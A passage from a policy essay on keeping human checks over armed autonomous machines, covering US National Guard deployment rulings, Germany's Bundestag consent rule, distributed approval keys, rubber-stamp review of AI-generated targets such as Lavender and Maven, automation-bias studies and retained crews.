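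In October 2025 Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois National Guard and sent Texas Guard members to Chicago. A district judge blocked him. An appeals court let him keep command of the troops but not deploy them, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, depended on the meaning of "regular forces" in the statute on calling up the National Guard. Both sides had assumed that the phrase meant civilian officers such as immigration agents, but six of the nine justices concluded that it probably meant the regular military. Five of them reasoned that the president could therefore call up the Guard only where the military was legally allowed to enforce the law but unable to do so. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids the military to enforce the law, and Trump had cited no statute that lifted the ban.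 He claimed an inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. But his lawyers also said that such protection was not "executing the laws", and if so, a statute about executing the laws could not authorize it.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about the reasoning. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse, too few police to stop it, and no regular troops close enough to help. Under the ruling, he wrote, the president presumably could not use this statute to call up the Guard in that case. Justice Samuel Alito objected that Illinois had given up in the lower courts the argument on which it won.

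Trump then withdrew the federalized troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but said he might return "in a much different and stronger form", according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit panel that had sided with him over Los Angeles ruled against him two to one. It held that a rebellion must be violent, armed, organized, open and directed against the government as a whole, and that nothing close to one had occurred.

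| City | Troops | While the courts deliberated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | About 4,000 Guard, 700 Marines | Troops stayed | Left by early 2026; court ruled against Trump in October 2026 |
| Portland | 200 Oregon Guard | Courts blocked, allowed and again blocked the deployment | Withdrawn after the Chicago ruling |
| Chicago | 300 Illinois Guard, plus Texans | Troops stayed off the streets | Supreme Court refused to allow the deployment |
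| Washington | About 800 at first, later up to 5,000 | Troops stayed | Still deployed; no appeal ruling by early November 2026 |

Many legal experts expected the Supreme Court to rule on the Chicago deployment within days or weeks, but it took about two months, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025). The delay did little harm to Illinois because the lower courts had already stopped the deployment. In Washington, a judge found the deployment unlawful in November 2025, but an appeals court let the troops stay while it considered the case. The Pentagon has since extended the mission to January 2029, according to Glenn's *Pete Hegseth Expands National Guard’s D.C. Deployment*. In late October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved more tactical vehicles, patrol boats and, for some operations, rifles, according to AP's *Hegseth allows National Guard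 to boost DC patrols with military vehicles*. Nearly 3,100 troops were in Washington in November.

A slow court can still be an effective check if deployment cannot begin until it rules. If the deployment continues in the meantime, a president can lose the case and still get most of what he wanted. Rules that give judges a say over armed machines should therefore require their approval before deployment.

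Trump can still invoke the Insurrection Act. Early in 2026 Vice President JD Vance urged him to use it against protests in Minnesota, according to a New York Times story summarized in Alaska Native News' *‘Alarm’ at White House After Vance and Miller Pushed Insurrection Act*. One adviser objected that the law was meant for armed rebellions, and another that the loss of public support would outweigh the benefits. Trump followed their advice, but they could not have stopped him if he had disagreed.

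### The Bundestag's consent

Germany requires the consent of its parliament, the Bundestag, before it sends armed forces into operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this rule from the constitution in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure:

1. The cabinet sends the Bundestag a request that states the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost.
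2. The Bundestag accepts or rejects the request by majority vote, but cannot amend it.
3. The government must ask again if it wants to extend the mission, usually after a year.
4. The Bundestag can withdraw its consent at any time.

In an emergency the German government may deploy troops before the Bundestag votes, but it must inform the Bundestag and promptly ask for approval. If the Bundestag refuses, the government must bring the troops home. In August 2021 soldiers began evacuating people from Kabul without a vote, and the Bundestag approved the mission nine days later, just before it ended.

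The Bundestag has never refused a government request. It came closest in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the deployment of troops against terrorism to a vote of confidence in his government and won with two votes to spare. This is not surprising, since a German chancellor normally has a majority there. The vote probably has more influence before it is held, because the government has to write down limits that its own members will accept. The German record also shows that requiring a legislature's consent need not paralyze an army, although most of these missions were planned and fairly small.

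The courts have been slow here too. In 2003 German crews flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war without the Bundestag's consent. In 2008, five years after the flights ended, the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have asked for it.

An attack on Germany itself falls under different rules. Declaring a state of defense requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag and the consent of the chamber that represents the states. If an armed attack has begun and these bodies cannot act at once, the constitution treats the declaration as made. A country could use the same default for automated defenses at its border, but it should not use it for armed machines in the capital, where a plotter could prevent parliament from meeting.

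The 2005 law defines an armed deployment by the involvement of soldiers, which leaves a gap for automated forces. A drone attack that officers in Germany planned and supervised would probably count, but a government might argue that machines operating abroad for weeks without human help do not. The law should count armed machines as well as soldiers, and each mandate should state how many machines the government may send.

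### What keys a constitution would allow

A legislature or court could hold a key of its own, in addition to the five holders in the earlier example. The machines could not act without its permission, however many officers agreed. Existing constitutions would allow some of these keys but probably not others.

| Key | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature must pass a law first | Yes for use at home; presidents would dispute it for war abroad | Already needs the Bundestag's consent abroad |
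| One chamber can stop an operation | Probably not | Yes, for missions abroad and for armed action against insurgents at home |
| A judge must approve use at home | Probably | Unclear, since the constitution gives the decision to the cabinet |
| States command part of the force | Yes, until the president federalizes it | No, although the states run most of the police |

**Legislative keys.** Congress can forbid armed autonomous machines inside the country unless it passes a law allowing them, because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. It probably cannot give the speaker of the House a signing device, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber cannot veto executive decisions by itself, and in 1986 that Congress cannot put an official it controls in charge of carrying out the laws. This counts against the proposal, described earlier, to make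 the speaker a nuclear approver.

In Germany, either chamber of parliament can order the government to stop using the armed forces against insurgents. An off-switch for armed machines used inside the country could follow that model, so that a plotter would have to win over both chambers to keep his drones armed.

Under a 1792 US law, the president could call out the militia against resistance to federal law only after a Supreme Court justice or a district judge had notified him that the courts and marshals could not cope. President Washington obtained such a notice from Justice James Wilson in August 1794, before he marched against Pennsylvania farmers who were resisting a whiskey tax. Congress dropped the requirement the following year. The 1792 law is an ancestor of today's Insurrection Act, and Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that courts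 must engage with that history when deciding how far to defer to the president.

Judges issue search warrants every day, and a special American court has approved secret surveillance since 1978, so approving the executive's use of force in advance would not be an entirely new role for them. American federal judges serve for life, and the president cannot dismiss them. A judge could reasonably assess whether the people outside a parliament are foreign soldiers or protesters, but would be much less useful for choosing artillery targets abroad, and American courts would probably refuse to try.

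**State commands.** Governors could command some of the armed machines, as they do the Guard. At present the president can take over a state's Guard with one memorandum. For machines, the law could require a judge to confirm a takeover order before the drones switch from the governor's signature to the president's. In Kavanaugh's example, the governor could still send help to the courthouse. The president would keep his current powers over human soldiers.

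A separate institution can also control something that the machines need. After the Second World War, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army. For several years the commission held the bombs' nuclear cores, so the air force could not arm its bombers with nuclear weapons on its own. In 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman started transferring cores to the military, which held most of them within about a decade. The main argument for the change was speed, as it would be for a similar change with drones.

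A modern version could put a civilian agency in charge of ammunition for drones based near the capital and divide control of software updates among several bodies, as the previous section recommended. Germany's constitution already separates the armed forces from the civilian administration that buys their equipment. But both report to the defense minister, so this divides the work without adding an independent veto. To provide one, the head of the ammunition agency would need a fixed term and a different employer from the soldiers.

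The simplest way to keep many people necessary for the domestic use of force is to ban automated force against people inside the country. Soldiers and police could still use cameras and unarmed robots, and could control an armed machine remotely as long as each person controlled only one. In 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. The rule would have allowed this, because it lets one person control one armed machine.

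The number of people matters because a large human deployment is hard to hide. Trump sent about 4,700 people to Los Angeles. If one operator could run 20 armed robots, 235 operators could put as many armed units on the streets. Each operator would have to be willing, but there would be far fewer people to persuade, and they would not have to face the crowd.

In the Chicago case, the Trump administration told the Supreme Court that regular soldiers were less suited to American streets than the Guard, because regular soldiers' main job is to win wars with lethal force, while Guard members have local knowledge and ties to the community. The administration's own argument supports a rule of this kind, since armed robots have no ties to the community.

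The rule needs an exception for foreign troops inside the country. The procedure proposed earlier for attacks inside the country could cover them if the duty judge also had to approve each attack in advance and confirm that the targets were foreign forces. This would guard against a president calling protesters invaders. Congress could put all this in a statute. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes replacing the current patchwork with a single law on using the military at home, with enforceable limits and judicial review. A president might claim an inherent power to ignore such a law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Congress can limit the president when it acts within its own powers.

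### Friendly governors and rival armies

Dividing command among institutions is a weak safeguard when one party controls most of them. In 2025 the governors of California, Oregon and Illinois, all Democrats, sued to get their troops back, while Republican governors in Louisiana and Tennessee welcomed deployments (Lonsdorf 2025, *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission*). Georgia had more than 500 Guard members in Washington in November 2026. A president who needs several thousand soldiers doesn't need the cooperation of all 50 governors, and the same would be true of state drone units. A state's drones should therefore stop working outside its borders unless the governor of the state they enter also agrees.

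Judges were less predictable. One of Trump's appointees cast the deciding vote against him in the Los Angeles case, and three of the six justices who ruled against him in the Chicago case were Republican appointees. This is some evidence that secure tenure protects judges' independence. Congress was a weaker check over the same period, but may become a stronger one in January, when the Democrats take control.

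Dividing command can also cause deadlock. If the legislature, a judge and a governor must all approve an operation, any of them can block it even when it is justified. That risk is tolerable for domestic force, where human police can still act, but not for air defense.

Dividing machines among separate commanders can also make a coup easier. Suppose a country splits its armed drones equally among four commanders, each with an independent 30% chance of joining a plot. A plotter who needs only one command has a 76% chance of getting it. If he needs two, the chance is 35%, and if he needs three, it is 8%. If a single commander controlled all the drones, the plotter's chance would be 30%. The split helps only if the plotter needs at least three of the four commands, or if the commanders who refuse him also resist.

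The best evidence on whether rival forces resist a coup comes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which uses data on security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 and detailed studies of individual coup attempts. Some rulers counterbalance the regular army by keeping presidential guards, militarized police or militias outside its chain of command. Coup attempts against these rulers were less likely to succeed, because the other forces had reasons to fight back. But counterbalancing did not reliably deter attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. Counterbalancing also made a coup more likely to turn into a civil war.

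Part of the increase in coup attempts may have a different cause, because rulers who already expect a coup are the most likely to create a new guard. But the resentment De Bruin describes is plausible, since a new force takes money and status from the old one. The rivalry can end in war, as it did in Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group outside the army's control. They helped the army remove him in 2019, and in 2023 the two forces went to war.

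De Bruin's findings apply only partly to a distributed veto, because the forces she studied usually protected a ruler from his own army and all of them answered to him. They would not necessarily stop him from seizing more power himself. Forces that answer to different institutions, like the state Guards, might do that better, but she did not test this. Drones could also make fighting between rival forces worse, because human soldiers often hesitate to shoot each other and drones would not. Letting loyal institutions switch off a rebel unit's weapons, using the separate off-switch keys for each brigade described earlier, would be safer than relying on one drone force to defeat another.

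### One command for the Pentagon's drones

The United States is now concentrating its drone programs. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. The command would have "service-like authorities" to expand autonomous and robotic weapons across the armed forces, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that these authorities would in practice mean control over people, money and purchasing.

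About three months earlier, Hegseth had put the Pentagon's unmanned programs under an office that reports to the deputy secretary of defense. The deputy secretary is therefore responsible for getting drones into service quickly and can also waive their senior review.

The military reasons for a single command are serious. The services run scattered drone programs, and the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly drones and the defenses against them change. Special Operations Command has bought its own equipment since the 1980s without becoming its commander's private army. The new command may also mainly build and supply drones for other commanders to use in battle. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that its approved mission stresses building and sustaining unmanned systems and that each service will set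 up its own component. The Pentagon has not yet publicly settled the command's structure.

The danger depends on who controls the software as well as who gives the orders. If one headquarters buys, updates and repairs most of the country's drones, a few of its staff could become able to use them on their own, whichever general commands them in battle. Forethought suggests a cap on the autonomous force one person can command, but nothing published about the new command includes one.

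Congress has a chance to add one. Vincent reports that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. The memo directs officials to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, according to the same report, but the memo adds that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The start-up money is supposed to come from a separate budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

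The Senate committee's defense bill proposed a four-star command for robot warfare in June, before Hegseth announced his (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Congress could create the command and still divide its power by letting it buy and test drones but not order attacks, giving a separate body the keys to its software, and banning armed machines from domestic missions. These conditions would be easier to write into the law that creates the command than to impose after a four-star general has run it for years without them.

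## Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Judges, governors and officers who hold keys to an army's weapons add nothing to a distributed veto if they always say yes, a practice called rubber-stamp approval. In the five-officer example, any three officers can release the drones, and 16.3% of wrongful orders get through. If one of the five signs everything, a plotter needs only two of the other four, and 34.8% get through. If two sign everything, he needs only one of the remaining three, and 65.7% get through, although the written rule still requires three signatures.

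Approvers stop refusing for several reasons. They may have too many cases, or too little time for each. They may trust the machine that prepared the case, or have no information except what the commander sends them. They may know that refusing will hurt their careers. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, according to the passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers could adopt the system's lists without checking why the system had marked someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source called the human staff a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The system marked 37,000 people, according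 to UPI (2024), which cites The Guardian.

At 20 seconds a case, one reviewer passes 180 an hour.

| Time per name | Names per hour | Reviewer-hours for 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 206 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 3,083 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 18,500 |

Someone in Israeli intelligence said in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. But 100 analysts working six hours a day could have spent half an hour on each name and finished in about a month. If the reports are accurate, the lack of time for review was partly a choice.

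Confirming that a target was a man would also have missed most of the errors. Ynetnews cites sources who said the army had tested a random sample and concluded that Lavender was right 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong.

The army rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants and that analysts must examine each target independently (The Washington Times, 2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check either version without access to the army's systems. Based on later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early claims about seconds-long approvals are probably incorrect. They think the strikes reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

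If so, hurried reviewers mattered less than the limits their superiors had set. Soldiers told the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths to kill one low-level Hamas member, NZ Herald reported. A reviewer can conscientiously check each target against such a limit and still approve nearly all of them. Independent approvers should therefore have to approve the limits as well as the targets.

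### Thousands of targets in Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied heavily on the Maven targeting software to give commanders information within minutes instead of hours or days. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of the people who might have spotted a mistake or refused to pass a target on were no longer involved.

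Suppose 20 people working ten hours a day review 1,000 targets daily. Each target gets 12 minutes of one person's attention, or four minutes from each of three people. These numbers are invented, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets or for how long. Reviewers with so little time might well start approving targets as a matter of course, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether that happened in Iran. The strike on the school in Minab suggests that review can fail badly even for a building, but Bloomberg did not report how long anyone had looked at that target or what part software played.

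Australian military doctrine sets no standard for judging a commander who approves an AI-written recommendation in under 90 seconds, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Without such a standard, it is hard to hold a commander legally responsible for a careless approval made under a time limit.

Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the number of lawful targets software can find is a larger danger. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, and armies have left many such targets alone, partly because they could not find them all. If a human staff finds 100 lawful targets a year and software finds 50 a day, an army can cause far more destruction without approving any unlawful attack. The argument is theoretical, and the numbers are only illustrative. If he is right, approvers need the power to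 refuse an attack that is lawful but unnecessary.

### Whether people trust the machine too much

Many writers blame automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, when human approval becomes a formality. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for this bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did in 23% of cases. They followed the human more often than the AI when told the adviser was thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more often when told the adviser was still in testing.

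Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

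The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make excessive distrust the more common error. That figure is uncertain because the analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, so it may include cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. The cadets were also volunteers who had studied military uses of AI, and Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

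*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, came closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the system recommended it than when human intelligence officers did, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared with more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

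Civilian research on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine studies used paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. The effect was much weaker among experts doing their usual work.

These results suggest that soldiers don't obey a computer blindly, but they are weak evidence about how carefully a reviewer checks his 900th case of the day. In the aircraft experiments, people also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while a Lavender reviewer reportedly started from the machine's verdict. Other work suggests that repetition matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, told American standards officials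 that users who see many confirmation requests start approving them without scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the machine is consistently accurate, so better targeting software may get less careful supervision.

### Approvers with nothing else to look at

In the two Patriot shootings that killed allied airmen in 2003, people were supervising the system but had no independent way to tell that it was wrong. In March a crew shot down the British Tornado described earlier. The British defense ministry's inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognizing false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily check with headquarters in the minute or so they had. On 2 April another Patriot unit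 shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By one later account, the software had again reported a missile that didn't exist, and the launchers fired automatically once the unit had made them ready.

Court approval can also become a formality. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret wiretaps in the United States, granted about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected about a dozen. That approval rate alone doesn't prove critics right that the court is a rubber stamp, because government lawyers know what the judges accept and can drop or rewrite a weak application before filing it. The court kept count for three months in 2013 and found that about 24% of applications changed substantially because of its questions or actions. If lawyers filed 1,000 applications and only one was bad, a careful judge would approve 999 and a judge who never read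 them would approve 1,000. The Bundestag's unbroken record of consent to military missions is ambiguous for the same reason.

The court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, four times in 2016 and 2017. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The judges had heard only from the government, so they would not have learned what the FBI had left out even by reading the applications carefully.

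### Pressure to say yes

People usually blame harmful acts more than equally harmful failures to act, as Kahn and colleagues note. Approvers left to themselves might therefore lean toward refusing, but armies often press them to approve. An Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that superiors "were always pressuring us" for more targets, according to Ynetnews. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum also adds pressure to approve by having officials record refusals as a risk.

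A designer can find out why reviewers rarely refuse by changing one thing at a time. The army could hide the machine's recommendation in a random tenth of cases, give reviewers twice the time in another tenth, and add a second intelligence source in another. If refusals rise only when reviewers have more time, caseload is the likely cause. To test for fear, the army could stop telling commanders who refused and see whether refusals rise. These tests would need a few thousand cases, which a busy targeting center has but a domestic security unit does not.

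### Is human judgment worth protecting?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics overrate people by comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Psychological research shows that real people in combat are biased, tired and frightened. Heller expects that, as sensors and AI improve, autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He would replace "meaningful human control" of each attack with human certification of the weapon beforehand.

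In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, proposed certifying autonomous weapons. She wanted people to choose targets in advance and testing to show that the weapons outperform humans. As an example of human error, she cited the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by American fighters over Iraq, which killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation attributed it to 130 human errors. In 2019 she thought computer vision was still far too unreliable for moving targets.

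Bo (2025), replying to Heller, disputes that it is useful to compare humans and machines as rivals. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his experience leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, and he authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. But he thinks a machine should not make the decision in close combat, because judging whether a child by the road is playing or planting a bomb takes more than pattern matching.

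His story supports Heller at least as well as it supports him, since a skilled person with several sources still got it wrong. One firefight could not show that AI can never make such judgments, which is his stronger claim.

Heller's argument mostly doesn't apply to a distributed veto, however, because it concerns who identifies targets more accurately. The veto has to stop a commander from attacking a target that he has identified correctly but should not attack. An officer who cannot tell two helicopters apart at a distance can still recognize his own parliament. Certification wouldn't prevent such an attack either, because a thoroughly tested weapon would reliably hit the parliament. An army can let software check identifications while people decide whether to attack. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, similarly wants American policy to define human judgment across the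 whole engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on.

### Remedies and how people get around them

A cap on each reviewer's caseload addresses the simplest cause of rote approval, which is lack of time. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, he can handle 30 targets a day. Fifty targets a day with three approvals each would then need five reviewers, and 1,000 would need 100, which a large army could staff. Commanders would be tempted to pack 20 targets into one order, so the cap has to count targets rather than orders, and it must still apply when the queue is long.

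A minimum review time is easy to enforce, because the signing device can block a signature until, say, five minutes after the reviewer opens the file. This prevents 20-second approvals, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the file, and it is unworkable against an incoming missile, when there is no time to wait.

Giving reviewers separate evidence helps more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. They need other evidence to do this, such as images from an intelligence service that the commander doesn't control. Auditors should count how often the two sources disagree. If the sources never disagree in a year, the second is probably copying the first.

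The same work recommends written reasons for agreeing as well as for refusing. But reviewers will soon paste in standard phrases or have an AI write their reasons, so it would be better to require one fact that came from outside the chain of command and that an auditor can check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody may give an approval they benefit from.

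Choosing approvers at random makes a panel harder to corrupt. Suppose a plotter has won over five of the 25 people who staff the five seats, and an order needs three approvals. If he controls the duty roster, he can seat three of his people together. If a court instead draws five names by lot for each order, the chance of drawing at least three of his people is 3.8%. But if he can keep resubmitting a refused order until 20 groups have been drawn, his chance rises to 54%. A refused order should therefore go back to the same people unless the facts have changed.

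Protected refusal means that an approver can say no without losing his post, pay or promotion. The law can forbid commanders to dismiss or transfer someone for refusing, but a commander can find another reason, so it is safer not to tell him who refused. Some digital signature schemes let any three of five key holders produce one joint signature that does not reveal which three took part. This secrecy also protects a key holder who refuses out of laziness or for a bribe, but a court could learn the names and question those who refused without telling the commander.

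### Planted unlawful orders

Approval rates are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the orders were bad. Testers can solve this by slipping in orders they know are unlawful. Similarly, some airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

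An approver who would wrongly approve 5% of unlawful orders has a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of refusing 60 in a row. So if an approver refuses all 60 unlawful orders in a test, testers can say with 95% confidence that his miss rate, the share of unlawful orders he would approve, is below about 5%. If he approves one of the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 refusals without a miss.

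The calculation holds only if he cannot tell the planted orders from real ones. If he recognizes half of them, only 30 count as evidence, and the limit nearly doubles to 9.5%. People are good at learning how to pass tests. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at one base had been involved in cheating on proficiency exams. The testers should therefore work for a court or legislature, vary the orders, and copy the style of real ones. Some planted orders should be lawful, because an approver who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

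Each planted test order should list drone serial numbers that don't exist, so that nothing takes off if three people sign it. Approvers should have to treat every order as real. Otherwise, a plotter could get a real order signed by telephoning them and saying it is only a test.

Testers also have to check each approver individually. If they spread 60 test orders at random over 25 approvers, one of whom signs everything, there is an 8.6% chance that none reaches him. Sending the same order to all five people on duty shows whether they make the same mistakes together. If each independently misses 5% of unlawful orders, a rule requiring three of five approvals passes about one unlawful order in 860. If they all miss the same 5% because the same false briefings fool them, it passes one in 20.

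Planting test orders suits a targeting center, where approvers would be unlikely to spot 60 of them among thousands of real ones. Real orders to use armed drones inside the country might come once in several years, so approvers would assume that every order was a test. That does no harm if it makes them read closely, but they would be practicing without fear. An approver who refuses 60 planted orders at a desk has shown that he reads what he signs, but not what he would do with a general on the phone and soldiers in the corridor. For domestic orders, giving approvers secure tenure and keeping their names secret probably matter more than good test scores.

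## Keeping human crews, conscripts and militias

Even after approvers authorize an attack, soldiers can refuse to carry it out. A country can preserve this check by putting crews in vehicles that could drive themselves, drafting ordinary citizens, or maintaining a militia of part-time soldiers.

### What large numbers can and cannot do

Suppose each person in a force has an independent 5% chance of refusing a wrongful order. This is lower than the 70% chance used for each of the five officers in the earlier examples, because a private surrounded by his unit has less information and less protection than an officer whose job is to judge orders. In a force of 20 drone operators, one person refuses on average, and there is a 36% chance that nobody does. In a force of 2,000 soldiers, 100 refuse on average, and the number is almost always between 70 and 130.

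If 100 of 2,000 soldiers refuse, 1,900 are still willing to act, so the refusals would stop only an operation that needed nearly everyone. Those who refuse may do more to stop it by exposing the plan. If each person independently has a 1% chance of warning an outsider, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 operators and nearly 100% with 2,000 soldiers. A commander can hide the purpose from the soldiers until they arrive, but he still has to brief the officers who plan the move.

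Requiring more people mainly makes a leader's chance of finding enough of them depend less on luck. Suppose he needs four out of every five people he can call on. If 5% refuse, he will almost certainly get enough, whether he needs 20 operators out of 25 or 2,000 soldiers out of 2,500. If 30% refuse, he still has a 19% chance of finding the 20 operators, but essentially no chance of finding the 2,000 soldiers. A large force therefore protects a country when reluctance is widespread, but adds little protection when nearly everyone would obey.

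These figures assume that people decide independently. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the whole force shares a reason to obey and nobody refuses, and a 10% chance that half of them refuse. The average refusal rate is still 5%, and 2,000 soldiers still produce 100 refusals on average, but there is a 90% chance of no refusals whether the force has 2,000 soldiers or 20 operators. A ruler can create this shared loyalty by recruiting from one region, religion or party.

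Soldiers also watch each other when deciding whether to obey. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarizes research by Christoph Dworschak, who argues that security forces decide whether to defect partly by judging who is likely to win. A soldier who sees everyone else obeying expects the ruler to win, and so has a reason to obey. Once a battalion has defected, the same reasoning favors leaving.

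### Crews in machines that could do without them

A retained crew is a group of people whom a military keeps in a weapon or unit that could run without them. The US Air Force says it designed its new B-21 bomber to fly with or without a crew, but it has planned to fly it with one. General Robin Rand, who commanded the bomber force, told Congress about a decade ago that he liked having a person in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. In an older example, the Abrams tank has kept a soldier to load its gun, partly because a fourth crew member helps with repairs and guard duty. Soviet tanks began loading their guns automatically in the 1960s. Fighter pilots are also staying for now. The Nation (2024) describes the Air Force's "collaborative combat aircraft" as drones that would accompany piloted planes on high-risk missions.

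Militaries usually keep crews for their judgment, for maintenance, and because an enemy might jam a radio link. Missile launch officers come closest to a crew kept as a safeguard, since engineers could have connected the president's order directly to the missiles. But even these officers mainly protect against a launch the president has not ordered.

A crew can stop a machine by refusing only if the machine needs them. If a vehicle needs all three of its crew and each independently refuses with probability 5%, about 86 vehicles out of 100 will move. If each refuses with probability 30%, only about 34 will. If somebody can switch the vehicles to driverless mode, all 100 will move even if their crews refuse. An "optionally crewed" weapon therefore gives its crew no veto unless switching modes needs approval from several independent people.

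Crews are expensive in three ways:

- **Money.** Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2023 that the new drones might cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35 fighter. They are also smaller and simpler, so the pilot accounts for only part of the difference.
- **Payload.** A pilot needs a seat, a canopy, oxygen and controls. If these and the pilot weigh half a ton, the aircraft carries half a ton less fuel or weaponry. A pilot also gets tired, while some drones can stay in the air for more than a day.
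- **Lives.** Suppose an army sends 1,000 vehicles with crews of three into a war, loses a fifth of them, and half the people in the destroyed vehicles die. Keeping the crews has then cost 300 lives.

Crew deaths make it hard to defend keeping crews everywhere. A government would have to tell 300 families that their relatives had died partly to make a coup less likely. But vehicles stationed near the capital rarely face enemy artillery, and they are the ones a plotter most wants. An army could keep crews in the armored vehicles and helicopters based near its government and use uncrewed machines on the border. It would then need the location limits described earlier to stop the border machines from driving to the capital.

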